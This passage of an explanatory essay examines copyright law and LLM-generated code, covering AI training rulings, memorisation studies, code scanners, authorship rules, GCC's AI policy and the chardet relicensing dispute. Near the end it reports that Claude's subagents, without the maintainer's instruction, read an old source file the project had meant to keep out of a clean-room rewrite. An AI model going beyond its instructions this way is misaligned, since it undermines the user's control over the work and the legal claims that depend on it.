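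The third ruling, by another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, went against the AI company ROSS Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The start-up had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. To frame the questions, the writers used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The district court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them. The Third Circuit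 agreed that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that the use was not fair, because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The court noted that ROSS's program was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. Copyright lawyers still expect the court's reasoning to come up in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. For code, the ruling seems to pose the greatest risk to a company that trains on a rival's program to replace it. A general-purpose model isn't built to replace any particular library, though it may end up replacing some.

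The ruling could also affect what counts as protected code. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong. Thomson Reuters's editors have little freedom because they try to keep headnotes under 800 characters and generally follow the judge's language. A programmer writing a short function to read a fixed file format has similarly little freedom. If courts protect the headnote, programmers may hope for similar protection for short functions, although they would still have to separate their expression from the method it carries out.

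Older software cases favour the AI companies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that Accolade could copy and disassemble Sega's entire programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected functional parts and no other way to reach them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java code was fair use, partly because that code was more functional than most programs.

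An AI company can similarly argue that it copies code to learn how programs work. Its case differs from the games company's because its model also learns how programmers express themselves and may reproduce that expression. Still, the fair use defence seems stronger for public code than for novels, because code is more functional and its authors have let the public download it. The argument's last premise, that no exception applies, is therefore doubtful in the United States.

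### The European exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It expressly covers computer programs. Some rightholders deny that the exception was meant for generative models, but the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4. That requirement would make little sense if the exception never applied to training.

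Rightholders opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine their work. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to do this. Ordinary open source licences probably don't reserve this right, because neither the MIT licence nor the GPL mentions mining. If the rightholder hasn't opted out, a company training in the EU can rely on the exception and ignore the licence's conditions, at least for the copies it makes in training.

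Opting out may be awkward for a project. Websites commonly use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what to leave alone, but GitHub controls that file for all the projects it hosts. A maintainer can put a statement in the repository instead, though a crawler may not recognise it and people who copy the repository elsewhere may drop it. In a case about a photograph in an AI training dataset, German courts considered whether an opt-out written in ordinary prose is machine-readable. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that it might be, but the appeal court held in 2025 that the opt-out was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when the copying took place.

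An author's opt-out removes the exception but leaves the licence in place. If version 3 of the GPL already lets a company make private copies without conditions, the company can train on the code under the licence, without the exception. The author could add a term forbidding AI training, but the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use, and the GPL lets recipients remove most added restrictions. An author who wants to prevent training altogether may have to give up open source licensing.

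The exception permits copying and adaptation for mining, but not distribution to the public, so it doesn't excuse a company whose model outputs someone else's protected code to users. Article 3 has a separate exception for research organisations, from which rightholders can't opt out, but it doesn't cover rights in computer programs. A university that trains on code therefore has to respect opt-outs, although it could ignore them when mining scientific articles to which it has lawful access.

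### From unlawful training to infringing code

A ruling that a company had trained its model unlawfully would not mean that all the model's output was "tainted", the word NetBSD's rule uses. ROSS infringed copyright in training its search engine, but the engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owned. A lawyer who pasted one of those passages into a brief would have copied nothing that belonged to Thomson Reuters.

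An LLM generates new text that could contain protected expression from its training data, but a plaintiff has to show that it does. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* argued instead that every output of Meta's model was an infringing derivative work because Meta had copied their books in full for training. Judge Chhabria rejected the argument in 2023, holding that they had to allege some similarity between the outputs and their books. He also called it nonsensical to treat the model itself as an adaptation of the books. Courts have since disagreed over models that have memorised particular works, but memorising one song or function wouldn't make the rest of a model's output a copy of it.

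A user isn't automatically liable for the training either. The company made the training copies, usually before the user typed anything, and a volunteer who later asks a model to fix a bug did not help make them. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. GitHub reads the decision as confirming that liability for other people's infringement requires culpable conduct, and that awareness alone is not enough. GitHub has an interest in that reading because it hosts other people's code, but the point about users doesn't depend on it.

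However, the user is liable for her own copying. If the model outputs a copyrighted function and she submits it to a project in breach of the function's licence, she may infringe copyright even if she didn't know where the code came from. The project may also infringe when it distributes the code. Lawful training of the model is not a defence.

Even if a model's training was unlawful, a patch it generates infringes copyright only if the patch contains a substantial amount of somebody's protected expression, which the contributor had neither permission nor an exception to use. To justify a ban, a project needs only the weaker claim that this happens often enough, and is hard enough to detect, that the project shouldn't take the risk. Servo's maintainers assert something like this, while Górny inferred it from the way companies had trained the models. A court's ruling on fair use doesn't change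 how often models copy, which depends on things like how many times a file appears in the training data and what the user asks for.

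## Whether generated code copies protected code

Suppose a contributor asks a model for a function that parses dates, and the result closely resembles one in a GPL library. The model may have memorised the library's function, or it may have produced the most obvious way to parse a date, as another programmer might. Even if it repeated memorised code, the contributor hasn't necessarily infringed copyright, because the matching lines may be too short or too functional to be protected.

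Models memorise more training text than they reproduce in ordinary use, and much of the output that closely resembles existing code contains nothing that copyright protects. Whether the output infringes copyright is a legal question that also depends on what someone did with it.

### What each term requires

A model has memorised a passage if its weights make that passage a very probable continuation of some earlier text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a training file, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The chance of an exact match is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens. If each probability is 99%, the model produces all 50 tokens correctly about 61% of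 the time (0.99^50), but at 90% this falls to about 0.5%.

Passing the test doesn't quite prove memorisation, because a capable model can also complete text it has never seen if the text is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages from outside the training data, and counts a passage as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than predictability would explain. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, though these are averages for particular models and test procedures. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data.

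Close similarity is easier to establish than copying, because it doesn't require showing what caused the similarity. A tool scores how similar two pieces of code are, and somebody chooses how high a score counts as close.

Infringement requires copying of protected expression. In a US court, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to her work and that the two works are substantially similar. If she can't prove access, a similarity so striking that it rules out independent creation may be enough, as Xu, Gao and colleagues explain in *LiCoEval* (2024). European courts don't use this test, but independently writing the same code isn't copying there either.

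*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) shows how American courts apply the test to programs. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai copied about 30% of a new program from his former employer's code. Nobody else at Altai knew, but the company still had to pay damages. Programmers who had not seen the original then rewrote the copied parts, and the appeal court held that the new version did not infringe. Before comparing the two programs, the court excluded anything in the public domain and anything dictated by efficiency or external constraints, such as the need to work with a particular operating system.

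An LLM user is in roughly Altai's position, because she relies on a model that may have been trained on the original code and can't tell which parts of its output are copied. Her ignorance may reduce the damages, but it isn't a defence to infringement. Courts have yet to settle whether a model's exposure to a work in training counts as access by the user, though it would be odd if using a model trained on the code let her avoid liability.

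### How often models reproduce existing code

Researchers usually choose an existing function, give a model some of the text around it and compare the model's version with the original. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo and 7,347 Java methods from popular copyleft projects. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used four smaller models whose training data is public. Xu and colleagues had earlier tested fourteen models on 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports an attempt to extract training data from the StarCoder2 models.

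| Study | What the model received | What counted as a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues | The method's signature (its name and inputs) and description | Score above 0.7 on JPlag, a plagiarism detector | 1.48% on average; 3.35% for the closest of five answers |
| Colombo and colleagues | The same, plus the rest of the class | The same | 9.73% on average; 19.50% for the closest of five |
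| Meeus and colleagues | The signature and up to 250 tokens of earlier code | Nearly verbatim, but only after training on the code | 0.3–1.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | The code before the function's body | Long, complex and similar, with an identical comment | 0–2.17%, depending on the model |
| *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* | Text from a training file | Reproduction of the text that followed | 45.5% overall; about 30% for ordinary code and documentation |

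The last row shows how much the largest StarCoder2 model could reproduce when prompted with its own training data. Contributors rarely prompt a model with the opening of somebody else's file, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The model reproduced licence texts far more often than code, at rates of up to 75%, probably because so many files contain them.

The 19.50% figure needs a similar caution because it describes a developer who already has all of somebody else's class except one method. A contributor adding a new method to her own project's class is in a different position, because that method doesn't exist yet. The surrounding code also makes a missing method easier to predict, so some of the increase may reflect prediction rather than memorization. Colombo and colleagues worry that once a developer accepts one copied method, it becomes part of the prompt and could lead the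 model to reproduce the next. Telling the model not to copy any known implementation made no significant difference.

To account for guessing, Meeus and colleagues compared versions of a model from before and after it trained on a given collection of code. After training on one Python collection, the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, reproduced 1.6% of the functions nearly verbatim. The earlier version reproduced 1.2%, so training on that collection did not explain most of the matches. They could still be due to memorisation, since the earlier version may have seen very similar code. The 0.3–1.0% in the table is therefore best read as the effect of further exposure, and could understate the models' total memorisation.

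In another 0.3–3.4% of cases, the trained model wrote a function that behaved like the original but looked quite different. Meeus and colleagues treat this as a leak of the original's logic. A company with secret trading rules might also see it that way, but copyright doesn't protect what a program does, so most of these cases probably aren't infringement.

All these studies compare the output only with the function the researchers had in mind, so they would miss a resemblance to other projects' code. Oscar Goñi, an Argentine computer scientist, checked generated code against a broader collection of open source software. Similarity may be more common than earlier work indicated, according to the summary in the OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025).

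The rates also come from models that are older or smaller than the ones contributors were using in late 2026. Larger models tend to memorise more, but developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, so it isn't clear whether the rate has risen or fallen. None of the studies sampled patches submitted to open source projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that models from around the start of 2026 still memorised code. OpenAI wanted to know whether SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test built from real bug fixes, had become unfair because models had seen the answers, so it had one model spend up to fifteen turns trying to get others to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some fixes, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment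 word for word. These were deliberate attempts at extraction, so they show that memorisation occurs but not how often models reproduce memorised code in normal work.

### Whether the model can name the licence

A match with existing code would matter less if the model's output identified the source. Xu and colleagues prompted each model to give the licence of any code it had repeated. GPT-4o gave the correct licence for 74% of its 47 matches, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for none of its 37. Only 25 matches across all fourteen models involved copyleft code, and two of those licences were identified correctly, both by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

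Twenty-five cases are too few to show how models handle copyleft code in general, and newer models may do better. But a contributor who relied on GPT-4o's answers would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, and she would first have needed to know that the code matched existing code.

### What a 1% rate means for a project

In 2022, GitHub told Copilot users that about 1% of suggestions might contain a snippet of more than roughly 150 characters that matched the training data. That figure is out of date, but 1% is a convenient rate for an example. If each patch has a probability p of containing a match, and the patches are independent, the chance of at least one match in n patches is:

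1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and 100 patches, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With p at 0.1%, it falls to about 10%.

Real patches aren't independent. If one contributor submits twenty patches from very similar prompts, matches will tend to cluster, so the project is less likely to get at least one match but more likely to get several. Risk also depends on patch size. A one-line fix is unlikely to contain a match, whereas a patch with twenty new functions, each with a 1% risk, has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

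The 63% is the chance of a match, and only some matches infringe. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty does. The chance of at least one infringement is then about 5% in 100 patches and about 48% in 1,300 generated patches, which is a tenth of the changes in a typical Linux release. So a small project might reasonably consider the risk negligible, but a very large one should expect to accept infringing code eventually. These estimates depend heavily on the one-in-twenty assumption, and there is no good measurement of the actual rate.

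### Why a match may not infringe

One of the fixes GPT-5.2 had memorized was for Django, a Python framework for building websites. The fix adds two lines that stop the login code early if the username or password is missing. Even though the model had clearly memorized it, a court would probably find nothing in the fix to protect, because there are so few sensible ways to write that check. The change Gemini had memorized was even smaller. It replaced the end of a search pattern so that usernames could no longer end in a line break.

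Longer matches can have innocent explanations too. Colombo and colleagues give the example of a Java method from a copyleft-licensed project, which GPT-4 Turbo reproduced with a perfect JPlag score, including the message "Too chaotic". The method solves an exercise on the programming site HackerRank that requires exactly that message, and many people have posted nearly the same solution. The project's licence can't give its authors rights in the parts that the exercise dictated.

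Xu and colleagues tried to exclude independently created matches by setting a demanding standard for striking similarity. The original function had to have more than ten lines and more than a minimal number of branches, and the generated version had to score above 0.6 for textual similarity and share at least one identical comment with the original. They derived this standard from an experiment in which one model completed 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 that it had almost certainly never seen. Twenty-four completions met the standard, all for functions from the training data. To check the standard, they gave that model and a second one another 20,000 functions. The 33 completions that met it were again all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers reviewed these completions and, on average, ruled out independent creation in 32.

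That is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't establish whose code the model copied. In the study's main example, the model's output shares six comments with a function from a GitHub repository. The repository's author had adapted a sample program that Google publishes to teach people how to use its spreadsheet service, and the comments come from that sample. The model's training data presumably included the sample from many places. The repository's author would have a weak claim over lines that Google wrote.

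A licence may permit copying. If a model reproduces an MIT-licensed function in a project that already includes that library and its notice, the contributor has probably complied with the licence by accident. If a model reproduces a GPL function in a GPL project, the authors' notices may be missing, but the terms are otherwise compatible. Reproducing the same function in an MIT project is a more serious problem.

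The standard can also miss infringements. A person may infringe by copying a program's detailed structure without its text, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to overlook some copying in order to avoid false alarms.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model can reproduce a function nearly word for word, its weights might count as a copy even if nobody asks for that function. Two European courts considered this question a week apart in November 2025 and reached different results.

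In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this because, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, according to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

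In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court found that both memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were acts of reproduction, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. The court accepted that the text and data mining exception could cover copying to prepare the training data, but not copies that remained in the model. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* mentions evidence that the model often assigned the next token of the lyrics a probability close to 100%.

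The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The London court was interpreting a British rule on imported copies and found that the model stored no copies, whereas the Munich court was convinced that the lyrics were in the model. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating an incidental effect of training as copying. The objection seems stronger for passages that take great effort to extract than for lyrics that a simple request produces.

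Neither ruling is final. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the issue, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. The Munich case was pending before a higher court in mid-2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

For code, the Munich reasoning would support a GPL complaint against a company that publishes its weights, but a contributor's liability would still depend on her patch. The Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for what they prompted, as the law firm CMS notes. That doesn't mean users are never responsible, since GEMA had sued only OpenAI's side. *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*, by the law firm Härting, warns that companies using AI could also face injunctions and claims for damages.

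### Filters, scanners and indemnities

Some coding assistants have a duplicate filter. GitHub's filter compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with public code on GitHub, and can block any match. This should catch a long verbatim copy, but a copy with a few renamed variables may get past it. The filter may also fail in simpler cases. Xu and colleagues cite a developer who complained in 2022 that Copilot had output large chunks of his code without attribution, even with the setting to block public code turned on. A project has no direct way to tell whether a contributor had the filter on.

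A project can run a code scanner itself to compare a patch with a large database of open source code. For each match, the commercial service SCANOSS reports the source, licence and percentage similarity, according to EclipseSource's *Introducing SCANOSS Integration in Theia* (2025). An LLM's output lacks this information. EclipseSource's demonstration worked as intended, though its developers had forced the model to output a known file.

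Free scanners exist too, but someone has to review their matches. In AboutCode's *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code*, an open source scanner matched 30 of 100 generated files to existing code. Its developers warn of false positives from common fragments that nobody copied. A volunteer who gets 30 alerts must decide which ones involve protected expression. This is the filtering exercise from *Altai*, where the court had an expert's help.

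A low similarity score doesn't rule out copying either. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, released a version rewritten with a coding agent and changed its licence from the LGPL, a weaker copyleft licence, to MIT. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version.

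Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, asked coding agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects from the ground up, with the original code available throughout. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 still scored below 25% similarity on JPlag. The scores also varied considerably by chance. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, three runs with the same prompt produced scores both above and below 25%.

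They also looked for subtler traces, such as distinctive strings and the outside libraries a program uses. Independent implementations of the same task often contained as many of these as the rewrites did. So a scanner can find long passages of copied text, but it can't reliably show whether a programmer worked independently.

The remaining safeguard is an indemnity, a vendor's promise to cover customers who are sued over a model's output. Microsoft promised this for its commercial Copilot products in 2023, provided the customer used the built-in filters, and OpenAI followed for its business customers. These promises suit companies with paid contracts, but a volunteer on a free or personal plan may not be covered, and a project that accepts the volunteer's patch isn't the vendor's customer. An indemnity also covers only legal costs and damages, and doesn't give the project permission to keep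 distributing the code.

### Whether people copy just as much

Defenders of generated code often reply that people also copy protected code. In July 2026 the developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, discussed whether an LLM user might infringe copyright without knowing that her code resembled anyone else's. Andreas (2026), a maintainer, answered that someone was more likely to violate a licence by carelessly copying from another project than by using an LLM. He saw no realistic way to check generated code for violations, and thought one line making contributors responsible for licence compatibility would be enough.

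Some evidence supports his view. Xu and colleagues found copyleft code in StarCoder's supposedly permissive training data, often because a file's licence differed from that of its repository. People were evidently moving code between projects without keeping track of its licence long before LLMs could write code.

People can also infringe copyright by unknowingly reproducing something from memory. In 1976 a US court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", even though it accepted that he hadn't copied the earlier song deliberately. A programmer who unconsciously reproduces a function she read years ago could be liable on the same basis.

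The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who demands that generated code carry no risk at all, since no project applies that standard to people, but it is weaker against a maintainer who thinks LLMs make copying more frequent or harder to notice. Someone who pastes a function from another project knows she copied it and can usually say where it came from, whereas an LLM user may know neither. An LLM user can also submit many more patches than she could write by hand, so the number of copies may rise even if the rate per patch stays the same.

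Researchers could test whether the rate is higher for GPT-4 Turbo than for people by giving programmers the same signatures and descriptions that Colombo and colleagues gave the model, then running JPlag on the code they write. Without a comparable figure for people, it is hard to say whether 1.48% is alarming or ordinary.

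## Who owns generated code and what that does to a licence

If a generated function copies nobody's protected expression, no other author owns it, but the contributor may not own it either. This worries some maintainers as much as infringement does, because nobody can impose licence conditions on code that has no owner.

### The human authorship rule

The leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns a picture. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal (Millett, 2025).

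The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the court looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a surviving spouse or children, and an owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. A machine has no comparable lifespan, no family and no signature. Millett accepted that a human author may have no children either, but thought the Act as a whole made sense only if authors were people. Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors of work they hire people to create. Millett answered that, under the Act, the employer is only "considered the author" of something a human made.

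The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended his case, but the refusal isn't a ruling on AI authorship, and the Court could still take up the question later.

*Thaler* doesn't prove that nobody can own an LLM's output, though developers sometimes cite it that way. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the court wouldn't consider this because he raised it too late. Millett also wrote that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI's assistance. So a programmer who spends an afternoon directing a coding agent is in a different position from Thaler, but the court didn't decide how much she would have to contribute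 to own the copyright.

### What a programmer can own

In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect generated output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). It thought that prompts alone didn't give users enough control with the tools then available.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the US Copyright Office's example, an image of a cat in a robe. The prompt specified some of what appeared, but the image generator determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added an incongruous human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

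This reasoning seems even stronger for code. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that accepts dates in three formats and returns an error for anything else. She has specified what the function does, which copyright doesn't protect, and left the wording and structure to the model.

She can still own parts of the result. According to ML Strategies, the Office recognised copyright in a person's own work that remains perceptible in the output, in the creative selection or arrangement of the material, and in creative modifications to it. If she gives the model a module she wrote and asks it to add error handling, she keeps her rights in whatever remains of her module. If she generates thirty functions, keeps twelve and organises them into a library, she may own the arrangement, but copying a single function would not infringe her copyright. If she rewrites 40 lines of a 200-line file,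 she may own those 40, provided she had real choices in how to write them.

The US Copyright Office decides what it will register, but courts can disagree with it. EU law requires free and creative choices by a human author, which probably leads to results similar to those in the US. Under a British rule dating from 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. That might be the programmer who wrote the prompt, though the courts have hardly tested the rule and the government has consulted on abolishing it. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an image because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices. The same generated function could therefore have a copyright owner in Britain but not in the US, which is awkward for a project that distributes one program worldwide.

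### Why copyleft needs a copyright

If a company ignores the GPL's conditions, it has no permission to distribute the program, and the authors can sue for infringement. But if nobody owns the code, the company needs no permission and can ignore the conditions. The authors could try to enforce the GPL as a contract instead, but the company would reply that it had never agreed to one.

A permissive project loses much less, little more than the power to require its copyright notice. A reader commenting on *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) made the same point, calling the MIT licence already very close to no copyright at all.

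How much a copyleft project loses depends on which code someone copies. Suppose people wrote 8,000 lines of a GPL program and an LLM generated the other 2,000 without creative human input, as a separate module that copies nobody else's code.

If a company copies only those 2,000 lines into a closed product, the project's authors probably have no claim under US copyright law. The company can keep its source secret, even if every file in the module begins with a GPL notice, because a notice can't create a copyright. (If the generated lines were scattered through the program and the company copied their arrangement too, the authors might have a weak claim over the arrangement.)

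If the company copies all 10,000 lines, the 8,000 are enough to sue over. The company can't lawfully distribute those lines without following the GPL, whose terms cover the whole work. In practice, it must either publish its version of the generated module too or leave the module out of the GPL program it distributes.

So the American rule gives little basis for the fear that a project could lose its copyright altogether by including a significant amount of generated code. The people who wrote the 8,000 lines keep their rights. But the company needs less work to escape the GPL, because it has to replace only the human-written part to get a program free of copyleft. If a fraction g of N lines is generated, that part is (1 − g) × N lines. Here that's 8,000 lines, and it would be 2,000 if 80% of the program were generated.

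The authors also have to show which lines are theirs. Under 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office expects them to disclose generated material when they register the program before suing, and to exclude it from their claim, unless the amount is trivial. A project that didn't record which patches were generated might struggle to do this years later, and the company could dispute one file after another. Even a project that accepts generated code freely therefore benefits from having contributors disclose it.

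### Public domain code in licensed projects

A participant in *Who owns the code Claude wrote?*, a discussion on FreeBSD's forum, said that Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, refuses generated code because nobody can hold copyright in it. The participant thought this legal reasoning was somewhat inaccurate.

If nobody owns the code, nobody can stop a project from using it. Public domain code is lawful to copy, modify and include in a program under any licence. The database SQLite is in the public domain, and many products include it. Even the GNU Project, which cares more than most about enforcement, does not always require ownership. GNU Emacs prefers that contributors assign their copyright, but they may sign a copyright disclaimer instead. It wants signed paperwork in either case because "simply saying 'this is in the public domain' is not enough".

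This reply refutes the claim that unowned code can't legally go into a GPL program. But no one can enforce the GPL on the unowned lines, so a maintainer may still prefer not to accept many of them. The comparison with a disclaimer is also imperfect, because someone who disclaims her copyright knows what she wrote and owns the right she gives up. An LLM user can disclaim her own rights in the output, but not those of an author whose code the model may have repeated.

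OpenBSD mainly uses permissive licences, so it would lose little by accepting code that nobody owned. Its stronger reason for refusing generated code is that it's unclear whether anyone owns the code. According to a participant in a Fedora discussion, OpenBSD's position is that generated code shouldn't be redistributed while it's uncertain what licence will eventually apply.

### GCC's policy

The risk is greater for GCC because it is a GPL program with decades of copyright assignments. In April 2026, GCC's steering committee gave a working group led by the developer Jonathan Wakely up to three months for an initial assessment. The committee announced the resulting policy on 29 July.

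Under its *AI Policy*, GCC for now declines "any legally significant contributions" that include or derive from LLM-generated content. Maintainers may accept legally insignificant generated changes if the contributor clearly marks them and they meet the usual requirements. They may also accept generated test cases of any length. The policy doesn't cover code that GCC imports from other projects, such as the error-detection library libsanitizer.

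Any contribution with generated content needs an "Assisted-by" line in its commit message. A human who understands the change must submit it and be ready to answer questions, and a human must decide whether to include it. Only a human may sign off under the DCO, and an LLM may not commit code to the repository.

GCC's policy still lets contributors use screen readers, text-to-speech, translation, and spelling or grammar tools, as long as they check the results. They may also use LLMs for research, analysis, debugging, finding and reporting bugs, and supporting human review of patches, if the output stays out of the contribution. They shouldn't send such output verbatim without thinking about it. The policy opens by asking everyone to presume good faith, including towards newcomers who haven't followed it yet. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

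GNU maintainers use an older term, "legally significant", for changes that require copyright papers. The GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes* sets the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text. Ideas and bug reports don't count. Nor does a regular series of repeated changes, so a contributor can rename a symbol in 300 places without crossing the threshold. Small changes by the same person add up, so three six-line patches would exceed it.

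The threshold is a rule of thumb. A court might protect an inventive ten-line routine, or find nothing to protect in a hundred lines that a file format required. The GNU Project also counts everything a person has ever contributed, which fits awkwardly with a policy on generated code. Read literally, the rule would permanently bar a regular GCC developer, who passed 15 lines years ago, from submitting even a three-line generated fix. GCC presumably means to count only the generated lines, but the policy doesn't state this.

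Copyright was the main reason for the policy. Wakely described an early draft that allowed AI for ideas and testing but not for writing code, on the grounds that generated code had an unclear legal status, was not copyrightable and didn't meet GCC's legal requirements for contributions. A contributor objected that many of his recent bug fixes had depended on AI tools, and that he had reviewed, tested and taken responsibility for every line. He also argued that American, European and British law all consider human involvement, so none supports excluding code merely because an LLM produced much of it.

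His legal point is fair, but it would make the rule harder to apply, because a maintainer would have to judge how much creative control each contributor had exercised, which she can't see from the patch. Counting lines is a cruder test, but it is much quicker.

The exception for test cases is practical. A test is much easier to take out than part of the compiler if GCC ever has to remove it, as lechynte (2026) explains in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*. GCC also loses little if someone takes an unowned test, since the tests aren't part of the compiler that users run.

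A draft policy for the package manager Guix, which did not pass, would have rejected "creative" output, because somebody might hold copyright in it, and accepted mechanical conversions and package metadata. The draft's criterion was originality itself, for which GCC's line count is a rough substitute.

### The chardet dispute

An LLM can also affect a copyleft licence from outside the project's contribution process, by rewriting the whole program. Relicensing usually requires the consent of everyone who has contributed code, as tuananh (2026) notes in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for over twelve years, wanted a permissive licence because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and he also wanted the code to run faster. On 2 March 2026, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, he released version 7.0.0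 under the MIT licence after a five-day rewrite with Anthropic's Claude.

Two days later Mark Pilgrim, chardet's original author, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard replied that Claude had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source.

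That was not entirely accurate. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard published a log of what Claude had read. He had directed it to three files from version 6 for reference data and help preparing training data, and said he had written nearly all of them. On 27 February, Claude's subagents, without his instruction, read all 567 lines of another old file while working on compatibility with earlier versions. The version history attributed 510 of those lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. The new detection engine was complete by then, and Blanchard found no sign that Claude had opened the files containing the old one. But Claude had learned about them in training, and when asked, it described the old design in detail from memory, with some errors.

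Exposure alone doesn't make the new version a derivative of the old one. Blanchard relied heavily on low similarity scores, but Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, and most people would call it derived. Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is more persuasive. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence score, while the new one narrows the candidates in twelve successive stages.

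Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the GPL, was not persuaded that the new version of chardet derived from the old. In a thread that Beasley (2026) started on Fedora's legal mailing list, he instead questioned putting an MIT licence on code that was apparently almost all AI-generated. The open source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Fontana is probably right about the copyright in the old code.

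Blanchard's two claims are in tension. He wrote that having Claude generate the code kept his "muscle memory" of the old version out of it, which helps him against Pilgrim. But the less of the expression he chose, the less of it he owns, and the weaker his basis for licensing it. His work on the design and his reviews may not be enough to make him the author of the text.

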